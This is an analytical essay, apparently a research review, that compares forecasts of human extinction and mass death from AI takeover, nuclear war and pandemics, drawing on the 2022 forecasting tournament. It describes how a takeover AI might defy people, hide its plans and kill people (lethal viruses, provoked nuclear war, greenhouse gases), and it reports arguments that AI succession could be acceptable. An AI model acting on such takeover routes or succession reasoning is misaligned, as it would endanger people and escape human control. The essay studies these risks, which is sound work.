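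MacAskill's 80% estimate is weaker support for a low extinction share than it appears. He is estimating survival after disempowerment, which is a broader category than takeover, and he thinks people would feel fairly comfortable with most forms of disempowerment. His estimate also stops at 2100. Several of his reasons are for keeping "some" humans alive, which an AI could do with a population small enough to count as extinct under the tournament's definition. His argument also depends on the kinder AIs being able to protect people from the others. If AIs were competing fiercely, one that cared about people might be unable to slow down to protect them.

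The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the probability of AI takeover at 22% and the probability that most humans die because of one at 11%, which suggests that about half of takeovers would kill most people. In an exchange with Nate Soares that appears in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, he also put the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%.

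Neither figure measures how many takeovers would end in extinction. Extinction requires most people to die, so on these numbers it could follow at most about half of takeovers, at least in the short run. But Christiano's 11% covers only deaths within about ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, so it excludes a slower extinction. He also warned that his guesses changed from day to day.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

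The largest disagreement is about the 85% chance that AIs would care about humans. A reader who replied to Greenblatt shared many of his intuitions but could not put the chance of AIs caring "even a little bit" above 10% to 15%. The reader gave only about 1% to concern that came from training, arguing that developers who managed to make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover too. The reader thought a failed attempt would more likely produce an AI that runs crude simulations of humans praising its work.

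This number alone can change the result. Greenblatt assumes that AIs with no motive to spare people would cause extinction if they expanded. On that assumption, the reader's figure implies that roughly 85% to 90% of takeovers would cause extinction, even before counting deliberate killing.

Christiano thinks such pessimism is overconfident. Humans care a little about weaker creatures such as cows, and he thinks they would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to what such creatures want. Humans are our only example of highly intelligent minds, so it would be surprising if we could be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and to appear kind. A very small amount of kindness would hinder an AI so little that training would put little pressure on it to disappear. He accepts that an AI would eventually lose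 its kindness if it were trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability.

Soares doubts that even humans are kind in the required sense. He guesses that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply grant its wishes. There are also many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of weak creatures, and an AI might grant people wishes that only the most careful could use without destroying themselves. Because so few forms of concern would lead to a good life for humans, he expects an AI's form of concern to leave people dead, though he is not sure his confidence is above 90%.

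Christiano's argument is a good reason to reject near-certainty of extinction, though we can't infer from one example how common kindness is among possible minds. Soares' argument seems stronger against a good future than against survival. An AI with a distorted idea of what people want might give them strange or miserable lives, but they would still be alive, so the takeover wouldn't count under an extinction-only definition.

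A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI could care slightly about the Earth and still prefer the extra galaxy it would gain by not waiting, since even a billionth of its eventual resources might be a whole galaxy. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent devotes a small fraction of its resources to a cause no matter how rich it becomes. He thinks most people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy, even if they cared mainly about maximising total welfare. His reply shows that this kind of caring is possible, but not that AI training would produce it. Critics in the same discussion thought it would be an odd trait for a superintelligence.

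Greenblatt's later comments also show how much he relies on trade. When asked, he attributed about 60% of his confidence in a slight motive to trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences. He put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at roughly 50% in one comment and 35% in another. Someone who accepted the 35% but gave no weight to trade would expect 65% of takeovers to involve an AI with no motive to spare anyone. Around 65% or more of takeovers would then cause human extinction, so the claim that most would leave humans alive depends a lot on whether aliens or distant civilisations would offer AIs something in return for sparing humans.

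Even if buyers would pay for human survival, they might not pay for the kind people want. A reader suggested that some buyers would prefer frozen or digital copies of humans, or a pleasant zoo. Copies would also be easier to sell to many kinds of buyer. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people considered nearly as bad as death.

He later raised the chance that industrial expansion kills over half of humanity, or does something equally bad to them, from 25% to perhaps 35%, and the chance that it effectively causes extinction from 15% to perhaps 25%. Part of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. He did not give a new total, but replacing 15% with 25% in his original sum would raise the extinction share to about a third.

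### Killing people to win

Other critics thought Greenblatt had underestimated the danger during the takeover itself. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity might release a lethal virus to protect itself from sabotage or missile strikes. Another reader suggested that an AI could trick nuclear powers into war, provided it had enough working robots and factories to rebuild afterwards.

Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Killing many people early could provoke a stronger response, and an AI that built power gradually might gain little from killing them at the end. He also guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Critics replied that coup leaders spare people partly because they want subjects to rule, and that an AI would not need subjects.

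The critics are probably right that coups are a poor guide. But an AI's need to defeat human resistance is a better reason to expect mass death than to expect extinction. An AI might gain a lot by destroying armies and governments and almost nothing by hunting down isolated villages. Hadshar reports that some forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued along these lines: millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little incentive to kill them because doing so would be so difficult.

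Killing everyone would also be difficult. Vermeer's team at RAND studied how an AI might do it with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, and concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It could instead arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, which would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

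Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to enlist people's help and hide its plans, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. These are serious obstacles for an AI that is still trying to take over, but much less serious for one that already has effectively all power, because it would control the factories and have little need to hide. After a complete takeover, human survival would depend mainly on the AI's goals. The AI might not need the goal of causing extinction, since Greenblatt's main route to extinction is an industrial expansion that kills people as a side effect.

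### Few deaths or almost total death

John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that a superintelligence would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. He thinks humans would resist if they saw the oceans starting to boil. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would kill them all to remove the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which it kills billions and then lets the survivors live.

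He also compares societies to other systems that limit damage until their defences fail. Hospitals limit deaths in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army may protect civilians from genocide until it loses. Most airliner accidents, his other example, kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts would kill about half the passengers. A superintelligence could likewise gain far more capacity to kill than it needed.

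Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would give up by keeping people alive. He argues that when current AI systems defy humans, they have often slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona. Some future systems might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed their own interests. If he is right, showing that an AI would need few resources to keep people alive does less to lower the expected share of takeovers that end in extinction than Greenblatt thinks.

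His overall estimate has three parts:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in zoo-like captivity
- 8% for a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% for it killing less than 1%

Levin then says that expected fatalities, given a takeover, come to about 89%. That can't be right if all three figures describe takeovers. Even if intermediate outcomes killed half of humanity on average, the expected death toll would be only about 33%. The 89% does fit if the 63% consists mostly of worlds where no takeover happens. Takeover would then have a probability of about 37%, and

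(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89%

where the 4 is half of the 8%. This is an inference, because Levin doesn't show the calculation. If it is correct, about 78% of takeovers (29 out of 37) would end in extinction or a tiny captive remnant. The share ending in literal extinction would be lower, but he doesn't say how much lower.

The clustering argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish which cluster is larger. Linch, a commenter replying to MacAskill under Hutchinson's essay, thought death rates below 5% or above 95% were more plausible than 35%, even in very violent takeovers. Yet Linch mostly agreed with MacAskill, who expects the species to survive. The airliner comparison is also loose, as Levin says himself. Nobody chooses how many passengers die in a crash, but an AI could stop killing once the survivors posed no threat.

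### What evidence could narrow the range

Better questions would remove some of the apparent disagreement. The same forecasters could estimate the probability of takeover and, assuming one happens, the chances that nobody survives, that fewer than 5,000 people survive, and that most people die. They could answer for the year 2100 and for 300 years after the takeover. Their answers would show whether MacAskill and Levin disagree about how AIs would behave or are partly describing different outcomes. The forecasts could still be inaccurate, and Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

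Experiments on AI models could address part of the dispute about kindness. Researchers could ask models to divide resources between their own projects and the interests of weaker beings, then ask again with a million times more resources. A model that kept giving the same fraction would have the kind of concern Greenblatt describes. One that stopped giving as its alternatives improved would fit the peach example. Researchers could also test whether a model wants people to get what they actually want or would be satisfied with simulations of people.

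Such results may not show how an AI would treat people after a takeover. A model might behave kindly in a test because its developers rewarded kindness, then stop doing so as it became more capable. AIs that seize power would also be ones whose training went badly, so they may care less about people than a typical model does. Studies of models that have already defied their developers might be more informative, especially about Levin's claim that such models tend to act irrationally.

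Evidence about how AI develops would also help. A single system with a huge lead could take the time to spare people, while several evenly matched rivals might have to hurry. Progress in robotics matters because an AI that still depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive. Trade with aliens or distant civilisations is much harder to investigate, and it accounts for more than half of Greenblatt's confidence that an AI would have any motive to spare us.

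## Where nuclear war and pandemics stand when mass death or collapse counts

If existential catastrophe means mass death, a hazard no longer has to reach people in remote places to qualify, and an AI takeover that kills hardly anyone doesn't count. Both changes should move nuclear war and pandemics up the ranking. The best evidence on how far comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated the risk of both mass death and extinction from the main hazards.

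### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others worked on existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined teams that mixed superforecasters and experts, and finally read another team's arguments. FRI gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

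Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. Those who scored well gave lower risk estimates. But the method may mostly reward knowing one's colleagues. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

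The tournament counted a hazard as a "catastrophe" if it killed more than 10% of living people within five years, or about 800 million people today, and as "extinction" if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. FRI did not ask directly about the collapse of civilisation. The catastrophe threshold is a reasonable but imperfect substitute, because a collapse that ended industrial farming and trade would probably kill more than a tenth of humanity, though perhaps over more than five years.

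FRI kept questions about pathogens killing most of humanity out of the main tournament because it worried that written arguments about how this could happen might help someone cause it. Participants instead answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. Unlike the AI and nuclear forecasts, the pathogen forecasts at these thresholds were therefore not tested through months of argument. Williams reports the results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and uses the later survey for the headline figures.

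### Nuclear war overtakes AI, but engineered pandemics do not

These are the superforecasters' median estimates to 2100. The last column divides the extinction figure by the mass-death figure. It is only a rough guide to how often a mass-death event would end in extinction, because the ratio of two medians need not match any one forecaster's view.

| Hazard | Over 10% dead within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Second figure as a share of the first |
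|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

AI ranks first for extinction, at about five times the figure for nuclear war and 38 times the figure for engineered pathogens. When mass death counts, nuclear war moves into first place, at almost twice AI's figure. Engineered pathogens are much closer to AI under this definition but still below half its figure. Even engineered and natural pathogens together reach only 1.8%.

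The superforecasters' spending choices followed a similar pattern. After the tournament, FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, and they gave the most to nuclear weapons. When FRI asked them where to put an extra $10,000, they gave the most to AI, possibly because they thought it was more neglected.

A lower threshold might put engineered pandemics above AI. In the main tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. There is no matching forecast for AI. To be consistent, one would have to be at least 2.13%, the forecast for AI killing a tenth of humanity, because any event that kills a tenth also kills a hundredth. It could still be above or below 4%.

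### Why the order changes

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many forecasters thought nuclear weapons could kill a tenth of humanity only if countries fired large numbers of them at cities, or if the war caused a severe nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Either could happen with existing weapons. Extinction would be much harder to cause, because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and countries would have little reason to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands.

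The 4% estimate for nuclear war depends a lot on the risk of nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Some also suspected that researchers who campaign for arms control had produced frightening models to support their cause, though one team admitted that the models' results may instead have led the researchers to campaign. If nuclear winter is unlikely, the estimate for nuclear war should be lower, and cutting it by about half would put AI back in first place.

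The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity, so most forecasters took the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero and had to judge how far above zero to set their own estimates. Some listed Cold War near misses and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. One team noted that estimates differed by a factor of ten or more depending on the starting point.

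The historical record is longer for pathogens, and forecasters mostly discounted it. Teams usually put the rate of natural epidemics killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at about 0.3% a year, which implies a chance of 20% or a little more by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%. They cited vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance, and one team added that many of the worst epidemics, such as smallpox in the Americas, struck people with no immunity to a disease common elsewhere. These are good reasons to discount the historical rate, but the discount is large, and a forecaster who applied a smaller one could easily rank natural pandemics above AI at the 1% threshold.

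Engineered pathogens have no such record. Many forecasters doubted that states or terrorists would want them, because a disease is hard to aim and other weapons are easier to get. This argument is strongest for attackers who have something to lose, and applies less to accidents or to people who want to kill everyone, a group that some forecasters did mention.

### The experts disagree with the superforecasters

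The next table gives the medians of each field's own specialists, again for 2100.

| Forecasters and hazard | Over 10% dead within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts on AI | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear experts on nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% |
| Biology experts on engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% |
| Biology experts on natural pathogens | 0.85% | 0.01% |

AI ranks first at both thresholds in these figures, so it falls to second place only in the superforecasters' forecasts. Engineered pathogens also overtake nuclear weapons for extinction. Williams writes that every type of expert thought biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction, but that does not fit these medians.

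The biology experts' numbers are also odd because they imply that about a third of engineered pandemics that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, while the superforecasters' figures imply about 1%. This is the tournament's largest disagreement about how often the lesser harm would lead to the greater. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey, half as many as answered the first.

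Comparing different groups of specialists also mixes up how dangerous a hazard is with how pessimistic its specialists are. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens too. If the AI experts were more pessimistic in general than the nuclear experts, that could explain AI's lead of 12% to 8%. But specialists don't always give higher estimates for their own hazard. The nuclear experts' 8% for nuclear mass death was the same as the median for experts in other fields.

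The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who agreed to take part and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

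Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of discussion. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially about dates too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. Strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

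### The date matters as much as the threshold

Nuclear war ranks higher relative to AI in the tournament's forecasts for earlier dates, because nuclear weapons already existed in 2022 and no AI could yet kill a tenth of humanity. Each cell below names the hazard with the higher median and gives that median first.

| Question and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death, superforecasters | Nuclear (0.5% to 0.01%) | Nuclear (1.83% to 0.73%) | Nuclear (4% to 2.13%) |
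| Mass death, each field's experts | Nuclear (1% to 0.35%) | AI (5% to 3.4%) | AI (12% to 8%) |
| Extinction, superforecasters | Nuclear (0.001% to 0.0001%) | AI (0.03% to 0.01%) | AI (0.38% to 0.074%) |
| Extinction, each field's experts | Tie (0.02% each) | AI (1.1% to 0.12%) | AI (3% to 0.55%) |

For 2030, superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI even under the extinction-only definition, so a claim that AI ranks first "for extinction" needs a date as well as a definition. Both superforecasters and experts also put nuclear war ahead of AI on mass death for 2030.

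The tenfold gap for extinction by 2030 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it separates one in 100,000 from one in a million, and people are bad at judging such small chances. When FRI asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An FRI employee, commenting personally, thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested that. The fiftyfold gap among superforecasters for mass death by 2030 is better evidence that they saw nuclear war as the nearer danger.

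### What has changed since 2022

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, and AI has since improved faster than they expected. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared 38 of the shorter-range forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four such tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

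This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' AI figures, which don't need to rise much to change the order. Their 2.13% for mass death from AI would overtake the 4% for nuclear war if it nearly doubled. Their AI figure for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. If their figure for mass death from AI rose by the same factor, it would exceed 9%. FRI did not ask whether such AI would also make nuclear war or pandemics more likely.

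But the accuracy results give no general reason to side with the experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well, and individual forecasters in both did no better than simply assuming nothing would change. FRI also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about risk in 2100. Nor do these results remove the doubt raised in the essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, which argues that no combined forecast of existential risk looks reliable, partly because we lack good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can do so over long ones.

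The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a newer panel about the same 10% threshold in May and June 2026. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one.

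If AI's share is 67%, it ranks first on mass death however the rest is divided. At 30%, its rank depends on the shares of the other causes, which FRI did not list separately. If the remaining 70% splits in the same proportions as the superforecasters' 2022 figures, nuclear war has about 48% of the total, AI 30% and engineered pathogens about 10%. This calculation combines figures from different people in different years, but it suggests that the 2022 order would hold under slow progress and that AI would rank first under rapid progress.

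It is unclear how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. It carries a correction because the institute had at first presented this figure as a plain probability. Kinniment and colleagues have since found rapid growth in AI's research abilities, which makes the slow scenario look less plausible than it did.

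The 67% also depends on which disasters respondents attributed to AI. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so much a part of every route to catastrophe that few disasters would not involve it. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same disasters and still report different shares for AI.

The pathogen forecasts are also out of date. In 2022 the median biology expert expected no bioweapon attack to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. A different group of experts, surveyed in the later study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. An epidemic of that size is thousands of times smaller than the tournament's threshold, so the study shows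 that concern has grown, but not that pandemics now rank above AI.

### A definition between extinction and collapse

In 2023 FRI ran a smaller "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Hadshar reports a median of 20% for the concerned group, who were all experts, and 0.12% for the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. The two groups then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

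The participants used a stricter definition of "existential catastrophe" than the phrase suggests. It covered extinction and any collapse in which the human population stayed below a million, or the world's yearly output stayed below $1 trillion, for a million years. A nuclear war or pandemic that killed half of humanity and ended in recovery would not count, and neither would a permanent dictatorship over billions of people.

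A rich world run by AIs, with a million humans surviving in it, would not count either, because its output would be far above the limit and its population would not be below a million. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard that world as an almost total loss, as would many people who use a potential-based definition. The 20% therefore leaves out some of the takeovers that worry people most, and we can't infer from the 0.12% how likely the sceptics thought such a world was.

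Nobody asked these 22 people about nuclear war or pathogens, so their answers don't rank those risks against AI. Still, the sceptics' 0.12% for AI is not much higher than the 0.074% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for nuclear extinction. If the sceptics shared that view of nuclear war, a slight change in either number could eliminate AI's lead.

### The best case for pandemics

At least one survey ranked engineered pandemics above AI as a cause of mass death. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100, the same as for all nuclear wars, and 5% for superintelligent AI. For extinction, AI ranked highest of the three at 5%, followed by engineered pandemics at 2% and nuclear wars at 1%. AI's two figures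 were identical, possibly because respondents thought that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

The survey was informal and was conducted years before modern AI systems existed. But it shows that people can rank pandemics above AI as a cause of mass death and still take AI risk seriously, since the respondents' 5% estimate for extinction from AI is higher than the AI experts' median in 2022.

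A more recent argument combines forecasts from different groups in the tournament. Someone who trusts biologists about pathogens but thinks AI experts exaggerate the danger of AI might use the biology experts' 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI. Pandemics would then rank first even under the extinction-only definition. For mass death, the same groups give 3% for engineered pathogens and 2.13% for AI. Choosing a different group for each hazard is risky, especially when one group has seven members. But it isn't absurd, because nobody has observed a superintelligence, while biologists have some relevant evidence about how diseases spread and kill.

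Michael Vermeer's article draws on a RAND study he wrote with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gives this view some support on physical grounds. In the study, pathogens looked more dangerous than nuclear weapons because disease spreads by itself. That should hold whoever the attacker is, so the study is a reason to rank engineered pandemics above nuclear war as an extinction risk. The specialists' medians rank them in that order, but the superforecasters' do not. The study is less useful for comparing pandemics with AI, which would be better than human attackers at reaching isolated survivors.

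Mirror bacteria, a hypothetical kind of organism, might reach those survivors on their own. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

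Mirror life weakens the usual argument that some people will survive any pandemic. Remote communities escape a disease that spreads from person to person, but they may not escape one that lives in soil and water and damages their crops. But nobody has made a mirror bacterium, the scientists who warned about it thought it was probably at least a decade away, and it is uncertain how well one would grow in nature. Their warning came two years after the tournament and gives forecasters a reason to raise the extinction figure for engineered pathogens, though the superforecasters would have to raise theirs 38-fold to match AI's 0.38%.

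Many people care about collapse because they think it might be permanent. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that humanity would very probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99% of people, since many survivors would have useful skills and much of the world's knowledge and equipment would remain. His main worry is that survivors might find it harder to industrialise again because earlier generations have burned much of the coal that was easy to reach.

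Doubts about recovery raise the estimated risk of permanent collapse more for nuclear war than for pandemics. If about one in ten of the nuclear catastrophes in the superforecasters' forecast led to permanent collapse, the risk would be 0.4%, about the same as their figure for extinction from AI. For engineered pathogens to reach that figure, about half of the catastrophes would have to lead to permanent collapse. A pandemic also seems easier to recover from than a nuclear war with the same death toll, because it leaves cities, machines and farmland intact. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people without ending European civilisation. Recovery would be harder if a pathogen stayed in the environment and kept killing survivors, and this scenario is the strongest case for ranking pandemics above nuclear war.

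## When replacement by AI would not count as a loss

An AI takeover that kills everyone would leave machines that could do science, build industries and settle other planets. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a future run by AI could be at least as good as one run by humans. If they are right, some takeovers that kill everyone are not existential catastrophes under the definitions based on the value of the future.

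Greaves accepts replacement by sentient AI, and even by unfeeling AI that creates happy beings, because she thinks it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings with good lives exist throughout the long future. She would apply the same test to a rival species that mutated and displaced us.

### How good the heirs would have to be

Someone who calls AI a worthy heir could mean that it would be sentient, that its life would go well, or that its civilisation would be nearly as valuable as ours would have been. These claims need separate evidence. Chickens on factory farms are probably sentient, but they have bad lives. A few thousand machines on one planet could all have good lives and still be far less valuable than a civilisation that might have filled a galaxy.

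Anyone arguing that an AI takeover wouldn't be an existential catastrophe has to show that enough of the future's value would remain, not just that the AIs would be sentient and happy. How much is enough depends on Greaves's threshold α, the fraction of expected value that an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe. If α is high, the AIs' future could be much worse than ours without the takeover counting as one.

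Suppose today's expected value is 100 and extinction would leave nothing. An AI that takes over has an 80% chance of being sentient and, if it is sentient, a 60% chance of having a good life. A civilisation of happy AIs is worth 50, and any other AI civilisation is worth 0. Expected value after the takeover is

0.8 × 0.6 × 50 = 24

so the takeover destroys 76% of expected value and counts at 50% but not at 90%. Now suppose that a civilisation of miserable AIs is worth −50. The chance of getting one is 32%, which subtracts 16 and leaves only 8, so the takeover counts at 90% too. If the AIs were more likely to have bad lives than good ones, greater confidence that they were sentient would make the takeover look worse.

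Two defenses of the takeover don't require the AIs' own lives to be valuable. The first is Greaves's case, in which unfeeling AIs create happy beings. The second is that humans would have done badly with the future anyway, which lowers the standard the AIs have to meet.

### Heirs that people choose

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller 2017) argues that once we can design artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, and can support them more efficiently, we should let humanity die out and leave them our resources. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and insatiable desires.

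Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we would sacrifice comparatively little, even if our choice changes who will exist. Many people already accept the reverse, that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off to gain a little ourselves. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even though the people who suffered most would not otherwise have existed. Shiller sees no good reason to accept this duty but reject the duty to improve future lives. He concludes that our children should be artificial, because human lives fall well short of the best possible lives and land, energy and materials are limited.

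Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes life better because achievements mean little without obstacles. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, and that it would be remarkable luck if humans already had the right amount of misery. Medicine might improve humans instead, but he expects starting from scratch to be easier. If humans add valuable diversity to the world, he thinks a token number in small communities would be enough. That number could easily be below 5,000, in which case Shiller's utopia would count as human extinction under the 2022 forecasting tournament's definition.

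Shiller isn't defending takeover. He says his argument doesn't justify forcing replacement on living people, and he imagines humanity dwindling over generations in the company of its artificial offspring. He expects these heirs to be good because designers can choose what to make, but in a takeover the designers have lost control of what they made. Living people could also lose an enormous amount, while his moral premise applies only when they lose little.

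Other defences of AI heirs have similar limits. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This is a reason to want heirs that resemble us, so it gives little support to replacement by an AI that shares none of our concerns. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions and revise their values in response to moral arguments. But people would hand over those decisions only once the AIs were aligned, coherent and well tested, and an AI that seizes power has not gone through that testing.

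### Heirs that nobody chose

Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what people want, would be morally valuable. As *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* explains, he separates whether an AI can suffer from whether we should be glad for it to get what it wants. The answers can differ, since a human tyrant can suffer and we should still not want the tyrant to run the world.

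Christiano thinks people who would welcome any AI descendants are comparing AIs to children. He finds it just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising something like profit.

Christiano describes one unaligned successor that he might trust. Researchers would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They would then test whether its members were "nice", which includes being willing to hand their own world to a simulated civilisation that passed the same test rather than risk extinction. If they passed, the researchers would give them control of our world. The scheme would be extremely expensive, and the simulated people might suffer. He would still prefer an aligned AI to a successor that was probably good, because an aligned AI would let people take their time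 before making an irreversible choice. The good successor is his Plan B in case alignment proves too difficult.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is more welcoming. In *The future of AI*, he suggests that we can view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and embrace it with courage and pride. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he gives four reasons to expect succession: humanity has no single authority or shared view about how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

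None of this shows that succession would be good. It could be inevitable and still be terrible, and we could owe AIs decent treatment without being obliged to let them replace us. Sutton's argument mainly suggests that humans will eventually lose control, which would raise AI's place in the ranking if the successors turned out badly.

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, deals more directly with how valuable the successors would be. He asks whether unaligned AIs would do worse than humans by the standard of total utilitarianism, on which the best future is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. He thinks they may well be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived over 530 million years ago. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes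 information, which both brains and machines could do. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips might enjoy making them, much as people enjoy owning luxury watches.

Barnett also points out that few humans are total utilitarians, and he expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Unaligned AIs that had learned moral concepts from human writing might do about as much good, or more. He concludes that total utilitarians should find the value of alignment unclear and plausibly close to neutral. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial perspective.

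In *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, JKM (2026) similarly challenges longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. JKM argues that human disempowerment is bad only if humans would have created a better future than the AI that displaced them. Humans might take factory farming to other planets or create digital beings that suffer. JKM also cites the researcher Tom Davidson, who has considered whether a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, since current AIs seem nicer than people and future AIs will be more competent. JKM accepts that an AI that is nice in training might not stay nice after a takeover.

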